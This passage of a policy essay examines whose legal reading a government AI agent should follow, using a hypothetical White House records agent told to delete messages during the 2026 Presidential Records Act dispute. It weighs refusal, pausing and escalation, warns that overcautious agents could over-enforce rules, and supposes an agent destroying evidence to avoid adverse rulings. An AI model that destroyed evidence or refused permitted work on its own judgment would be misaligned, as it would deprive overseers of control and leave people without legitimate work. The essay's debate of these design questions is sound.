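A duty to correct similar cases would fill the largest gap in these safeguards. When a tribunal rejects an encoded reading, the agency would have to either appeal within a fixed time or stop using the reading and reopen every decision that relied on it. An agency with an audit trail could find most of those decisions with a single search, but it could not identify people who never applied because they had checked the published rule and seen that the program would refuse them.

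## Whose legal interpretation a government AI system should follow

Courts can correct an encoding after somebody challenges it, but a government AI system often has to act before any court has ruled. The agency's lawyers may read a statute in a way that conflicts with its plain words, so the system's designers have to decide in advance whose reading it will treat as the law.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

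*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how such a system might behave. It proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. A law-following AI would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The alternative is what the paper calls an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt its principal. The paper compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps carefully to the speed limit.

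O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, think it matters most in government that AI systems follow the law, because the threat of punishment works badly there. Immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, and a president can pardon crimes. They list fear of prison, damage to reputation and ordinary conscience among the reasons human officials still have to refuse an illegal order. If an illegal order needs 200 people to carry it out, some of them may resign or call a journalist. Copies of a merely obedient program will not, because the program has none of these reasons to refuse.

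The proposal would not require agents to obey every law perfectly. Central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law matter most, and an agent could sometimes take an action that it thinks might be illegal. In government, somebody would have to demonstrate that an agent follows the law before putting it to work.

That demonstration needs an answer key, which may take one side of an open question, as Bae's test for Korean programs did. It hardly matters who writes the key for an order to kill a political rival, but when an order's legality is in dispute, the key's writer settles the dispute for every agent that passes the test.

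### An order to delete messages

A dispute of this kind arose in Washington in April 2026. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes a president's official records public property. Staff who send a work message from a personal account must copy it to an official account, or forward it there within 20 days. The president may destroy records that no longer have value, but must first get the written views of the Archivist, who runs the National Archives. If the Archivist thinks Congress may be interested, the president must wait at least 60 days.

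In *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act*, issued on 1 April 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that the whole Act is invalid and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates". OLC is the part of the Justice Department that advises the White House and other agencies on the law. It argued that Congress can demand a president's papers only for a valid legislative purpose, and that keeping them for posterity is not one. It also pointed out that presidents had owned their papers for almost two centuries. In 1977 the Supreme Court had upheld an earlier law that took control of Richard Nixon's tapes and papers, but OLC considered that case different and, in any event, wrongly decided.

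The next day, the White House Counsel sent staff new guidance. They still had to keep emails and documents, but should keep a text message only if it was the sole record of a decision or contained information not available elsewhere.

Historians and watchdog groups sued. In a *Memorandum Opinion* issued on 20 May 2026, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the Act likely constitutional. He ordered White House offices and staff to comply with it and not to rely on the OLC opinion or the new guidance. CBS News reports that the injunction took effect on 26 May. It does not cover the President, the Vice President, the National Archives or the Justice Department.

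The government appealed. Its only argument is that the entire Act is unconstitutional, according to *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026), a page from American Oversight, one of the groups that sued. The appeals court heard the case on 16 October. Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, describes the panel as deeply doubtful, although one of the three judges also raised concerns about the Act. No ruling had appeared by early December.

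Now add an invented AI agent that manages records for White House staff. On 10 April an aide tells it to delete last week's work messages from six colleagues' personal phones. Nobody has copied the messages to an official account, but a memo records the decisions in them. The same aide gives a similar order in June. An agent that looked to only one authority would act as follows:

| Whose reading it follows | 10 April | June, with the injunction in force |
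|---|---|---|
| White House lawyers | Deletes | Deletes unless the lawyers have replaced their guidance |
| President or Attorney General | Deletes | Deletes unless one of them tells staff to obey the court |
| Predicted court ruling | Probably keeps | Keeps |
| The model's own reading | Probably keeps | Probably keeps |
| A separate panel | Keeps until the panel decides | Keeps |

In June, the court order binds the aide however the agent interprets the Act. Federal injunctions also cover the agents and employees of the people they name, but courts have always taken those words to mean humans. So if the software deletes the messages, the staff who run it risk contempt of court. Any acceptable design should therefore rank a court order that binds its operators above everything else in the table. The choice of authority matters most in April, and in the many disputes where a court never issues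 an order.

### The agency's own lawyers

Most government software already follows the legal interpretation of the agency's lawyers. The head of an agency normally has the power to make decisions under a statute, and the agency's lawyers advise on how to use that power. Their advice doesn't bind a court, but employees usually have to follow the instructions based on it.

The best reason to give an AI agent the same instructions is that these lawyers know the programme, including which exceptions matter, and can answer a question the same afternoon. An agent that had to get every doubtful point settled elsewhere would be useless for routine work.

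In the records case, though, the answer depends on which agency employs the lawyers. After the OLC opinion, the National Archives continued to preserve earlier presidents' records and answer requests for them. Judge Bates cited an appeals court's observation that an agency does not necessarily adopt every OLC opinion, even though the executive branch considers them authoritative. So an agent at the Archives and an agent at the White House could have treated the same statute differently at the same time.

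The lawyers also work for the people whose plans they review. An agent told to follow "legal advice" will have only the advice it is given, and an agency can leave awkward advice in draft, as happened with Robodebt. An agency that uses this design should give the agent only finished advice with a named author, and should log which advice the agent relied on. An investigator could then find out who gave the advice, though the advice could still be wrong.

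### The President and the Attorney General

The Constitution gives the executive power to the president, and since 1789 a statute has made the attorney general responsible for advising the president on questions of law. The attorney general has passed most of this work to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* describes OLC's opinions as binding on the executive "as a matter of custom".

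President Trump put part of this custom into writing in February 2025. Section 7 of Executive Order 14215 makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States without permission from the President or written permission from the Attorney General. Democratic Party committees brought an early challenge because they feared the order's effect on the Federal Election Commission, but a federal judge dismissed it because they had not shown that the order had harmed them. The order appears to remain in force.

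Section 7 of the order covers employees, not software, but it can still affect an AI system through the people who set the system up. An official who writes an agent's instructions is performing official duties, and so would have to include the President's reading of a statute if there is one. It is less clear whether an official breaks the rule by installing an agent that sometimes refuses requests on legal grounds. A refusal to one aide is hardly the position of the United States, but a White House that disliked refusals could argue otherwise, or could amend the order to cover software by adding one sentence.

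There is a good argument for having government AI systems follow the president's interpretation of the law. When agencies read the same law differently, the government treats people unequally, so somebody has to choose between the readings. Voters can remove a president and courts can overrule one, but nobody elected the engineers who would otherwise decide which reading of the Constitution an AI agent follows.

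Requiring government AI agents to follow a legal interpretation other than the president's also raises a constitutional objection. If the president must be able to direct the executive branch, a law that fills it with such agents would take away some of that control. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) relied on a similar idea when it cited its own earlier view that a president may decline to enforce statutes he considers unconstitutional.

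A law that told AI agents to refuse clearly illegal orders would probably survive the objection that it takes power from the president. Human officials swear to support the Constitution, not the president, and few people would say that an official who refuses to commit a crime has usurped presidential power. Judge Bates wrote that the president "is not free to disregard valid laws" and has a constitutional duty to see that they are carried out. The objection would be much stronger against a law that told agents to prefer a committee's view to the president's on every contested question.

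The records case shows the main weakness of this option. The Act restrains the president, but the president's own counsel asked whether it was valid, and OLC, which the president controls, answered. In 1978 OLC had told Congress that the bill raised "no substantial separation of powers problems". It now rejects that advice. An agent tied to OLC would have switched overnight from treating the Act as binding to treating it as void, without a new statute or a court decision about the Act.

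OLC may have been right to change its mind, but Shaub (2026), in *A New Low?*, calls OLC's claim extraordinary, and according to Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*, almost no scholar had questioned the Act before. A human records officer who found the opinion surprising could have delayed, asked questions or complained to Congress, whereas an agent built to treat OLC as final would have started deleting on the day its instructions changed.

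### What the courts would probably decide

In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, described the law as prophecies of what the courts will do. An AI agent could apply this view by estimating how a court would rule on an action before taking it, and refusing if the risk of illegality was too high. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues treat such prediction as a crucial task for law-following agents.

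The legal basis for having an agent follow the courts' interpretation is their power to say what the law is, which became more important when *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies in 2024. An agent that follows its agency's reading is now less likely to be following one that a court would accept. Judges still leave room for the agency where Congress has given it discretion, for instance by using a word like "reasonable". *Loper Bright* also applies to how judges decide cases, not to whom government employees must obey, so an agent could follow the Attorney General's reading of a statute without violating the ruling, even if that reading was likely to lose in court.

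The great advantage of prediction is that the person giving the order does not control the standard. In April 2026 it would probably have saved the messages. The Supreme Court had upheld the law about Nixon's papers, and presidents of both parties had complied with the 1978 Act for almost half a century, so an agent could easily have predicted that a district judge would side with Congress.

The agent would also have had to decide which court's ruling to predict. Much of OLC's opinion rests on recent Supreme Court decisions that favour presidential power, and the present Court might find it more persuasive than Judge Bates did. An agent could reasonably put the chance that the Act survives at 90% in the district court and 70% in the Supreme Court. If it were instructed to accept at most a 20% risk of illegality, it would refuse on either estimate. But if the arguments for the Act were weaker,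 one estimate could be above 20% and the other below it, and the agent's decision would then depend on which court it chose.

Many questions never reach a court. The groups that sued had to show that the new policy threatened to harm them, and they succeeded because they regularly request presidential records and because the White House had put its policy in a memo. If an agent had deleted the messages without such a memo, nobody outside would have known. Even under the Act, an appeals court has held that judges cannot review a president's decision to destroy records once the required steps are complete. An agent should therefore ask how a court would rule if it knew all the facts and had the power to decide. If it asked only whether a court would stop it, it would correctly answer no and delete the messages.

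A powerful agent could also make its own predictions come true. It could avoid a ruling that a deletion was illegal by deleting the evidence that anything had existed. An agent that drafts the government's briefs or decides which claims to settle can also keep an awkward question from reaching judges, as Australian officials did with a Robodebt test case. The agent that makes the predictions should therefore have no role in the litigation, and it should not take its own later actions into account when predicting.

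A government AI agent should obey a court order in full where it applies. Elsewhere, it should treat the decision as evidence of what the law means, giving it more weight if other courts agree and less if an appeal seems likely to succeed. If every agent instead updated whenever a court ruled, any one of the more than 600 federal district judges could quickly change how the entire government behaves. The law does not give a single judge that much influence. Other judges need not follow a district court's decision, and in 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect everyone rather than only the people who sued.

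Even a good forecast of a legal conclusion does not explain it. According to the workshop report from O'Keefe and colleagues, people need an explanation as well as a prediction. Published judgments are an imperfect source for both, because judges often leave out parts of their reasoning. If an aide asks why the agent refused, the agent should quote the Act and the 1977 case rather than give a probability.

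### The model's own reading

An AI agent could also act on its own best interpretation of the law. No statute gives a language model authority to do this. The nearest comparison is an official who has sworn an oath and must sometimes decide alone whether an order is illegal.

This option is more attractive than it sounds, because every other authority can fail or come under pressure. If the president, the attorney general and the agency's lawyers all approved a plan to arrest opposition candidates, the only remaining safeguard before a court could act might be an AI agent that can read the law for itself. The workshop report also cites research in which models judged what is reasonable much as jurors do. Both gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost, although most scholars think cost should matter more. The models sometimes differed from people on other questions.

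Workshop participants asked whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, which interprets a law by its wording, or a purposivist, which interprets it by its aims. The report leaves the question open but stresses that designers have to choose, and that the agent will then apply their choice automatically on a huge scale.

Whose interpretation the agent follows could decide whether it keeps the six colleagues' messages, even if the Act is valid. The government argued that Congress cannot have meant to keep informal texts that add nothing to the record. A purposivist agent might accept this argument about purpose, since a memo already records the decisions. Judge Bates rejected it because the section on personal accounts contains no such exception. A textualist agent would agree with him and keep the messages.

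Neither textualism nor purposivism settles every case. A purposivist could just as well argue that the Act exists to preserve history, and that historians learn a lot from how people talked before they wrote a formal memo. A textualist would still have to decide whether the text message "what room for the meeting" is a presidential record. The White House guidance gave that message as an example of something staff need not keep, and the judge accepted that some messages probably contain nothing meaningful.

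Some participants at the workshop preferred that agents owe duties to a wider group, which might include the general public or even "the Constitution". An agent would then balance those duties, much as a trustee does. This might produce more thoughtful decisions, but it makes it harder to settle whose interpretation the agent should follow, because the public cannot tell the agent what it wants and the parties disagree about what the Constitution means.

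An AI agent's own reading of the law comes largely from the company that trained it, which is the decisive problem with relying on that reading. If the agent followed Congress's interpretation over the President's, a private developer's training choices would in effect settle the dispute. Another developer's model might follow the President's interpretation, and the government could choose its supplier accordingly. The model's own reading is best reserved for flagrant cases, where all plausible readings agree. The validity of the Records Act is not quite such a case, even though most lawyers who have written about it think OLC is wrong.

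### A separate panel, and how Korea does it

A legislature could instead create a body that rules on legal questions for government AI systems. It might consist of retired judges and specialists serving fixed terms, and it would publish its reasons. Agencies would submit doubtful questions, and every system would follow the answer until a court or the legislature changed it.

The panel would be independent of the agency that wants to act, and it could answer questions that no court would ever hear. It could also hear both sides before an agent acts. In the records case, it could have asked the Archivist and the historians for their views while the messages stayed where they were.

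The United States has no such panel. The constitutional objection would be strongest if the panel could overrule the president, and OLC would almost certainly raise it. The April opinion cites OLC's 1996 advice that even an inspector general for the president's own office would be unconstitutional, although the president would have had some control over the inspector's access to information. A panel that only advises would be less open to this objection, but a president could ignore its advice.

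A panel also has to be quick and hard to capture. If the president appoints all the members, it may soon resemble OLC, and if Congress does, it may be used against the president. A mistake by the panel would affect every agent at once, so outsiders would need a way to ask it to reconsider.

In Korea, when the meaning of a statute is unclear, the responsible ministry gives its view, and an agency or citizen can ask the Ministry of Government Legislation for an official interpretation. The administration generally follows these interpretations, but they do not bind the courts. An AI agent in a Korean agency could therefore follow them unless a court disagreed.

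The arrangement suits disputes like the one about small companies' grace period, where agencies need one answer and nobody in the government has much to gain from either reading. It separates the office that interprets the statute from the office that applies it, and a court can still correct both. But the Ministry of Government Legislation is also part of the executive, so it would have much the same difficulty as OLC in a dispute about the limits of executive power.

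### Refusing, pausing and asking

An agent can act when the authorities agree. If they conflict, its designer can have it refuse, pause or pass the question to a person, but each option has drawbacks.

**Refusing** gives the most protection against an illegal order. But if the appeals court or the Supreme Court accepts OLC's argument, an agent that refused in April will have disobeyed a lawful instruction from an elected president's staff for months. A refusal may also achieve little, because the aide can delete the messages by hand. Refusing works better if the agent logs the request where the aide cannot alter the record.

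An agent that refuses whenever it has a doubt would also enforce the law more strictly than people are used to. The workshop report warns that automatic compliance can result in strict enforcement of rules that officials rarely enforced and that legislators never expected anyone to apply so aggressively. If a records agent objected to every "call me", White House staff would soon stop using it.

Pausing makes sense when the action is hard to undo. Suppose that deleting records illegally does 100 times as much harm as keeping them for two months when deletion was legal. If *p* is the chance that deletion is illegal, the expected harm is 100*p* from deleting and 1 − *p* from waiting, so waiting is better whenever *p* is more than about 1%. An agent that thought the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) was 95% likely to be right that deletion is legal should still keep the records.

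The threshold is very different for a benefit payment. If leaving an eligible person without money does five times as much harm as paying an ineligible one, the agent should pay unless it estimates the probability that the person is ineligible at more than about 83%. Pausing can also do harm, because the claimant's rent is due on Friday. In both examples, the decision depends mostly on a ratio of harms that no statute supplies. Somebody with authority to make policy should set and publish that ratio.

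**Asking a person**, or escalating, gives the decision to someone who can be held responsible for it. The main drawback is the time it takes. If an agent handles 200,000 records a day and flags one in every thousand, it produces 200 questions a day. At 15 minutes each, they would take 50 hours to answer, a full day's work for about seven lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that law-following agents would be much less attractive if they had to consult a lawyer on every legal question.

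Whom the records agent asks also matters. If it escalates to the White House Counsel, the answer will come from the office that wrote the guidance that caused the doubt. Writing to Congress or the Archivist may disclose confidential advice, which is the harm the government says the Act causes. The Act's procedure for destroying records is a reasonable compromise. The Archivist belongs to the executive branch and cannot veto the president's decision to destroy records, but can make sure Congress hears about it while the records still exist.

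Sometimes the agent can avoid the conflict. It could offer to copy the messages to official accounts before deleting them from the phones, which would probably satisfy the Act. An aide who only wanted to tidy up the phones should accept this offer, so a refusal would suggest that the aide wanted the messages gone.

A workable design would probably combine these responses:

1. If a court order binds the people who run the agent, it obeys the order, whatever OLC or the agency's lawyers think.
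2. If no order applies and every plausible reading makes the action illegal, it refuses.
3. If the law is in real dispute and the action cannot be undone, it looks for a lawful alternative. If there is none, it pauses for a fixed period and notifies an official outside the office that gave the order.
4. If the action can be undone, it follows the executive's official interpretation and records whose reading it used, so that somebody can reverse the decision later.

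On 10 April, this agent would have kept the messages under the third rule and notified the Archivist. A 60-day pause would have ended on 9 June, two weeks after the injunction took effect. With a 30-day pause, the messages would have been gone ten days before Judge Bates ruled, so the length of the pause is an important legal choice.

The design also depends on the president being willing to keep it. If the White House can replace its software, it can swap a cautious agent for an obedient one. Congress could require cautious agents by statute, but the Office of Legal Counsel might then advise the president that the statute was unconstitutional.
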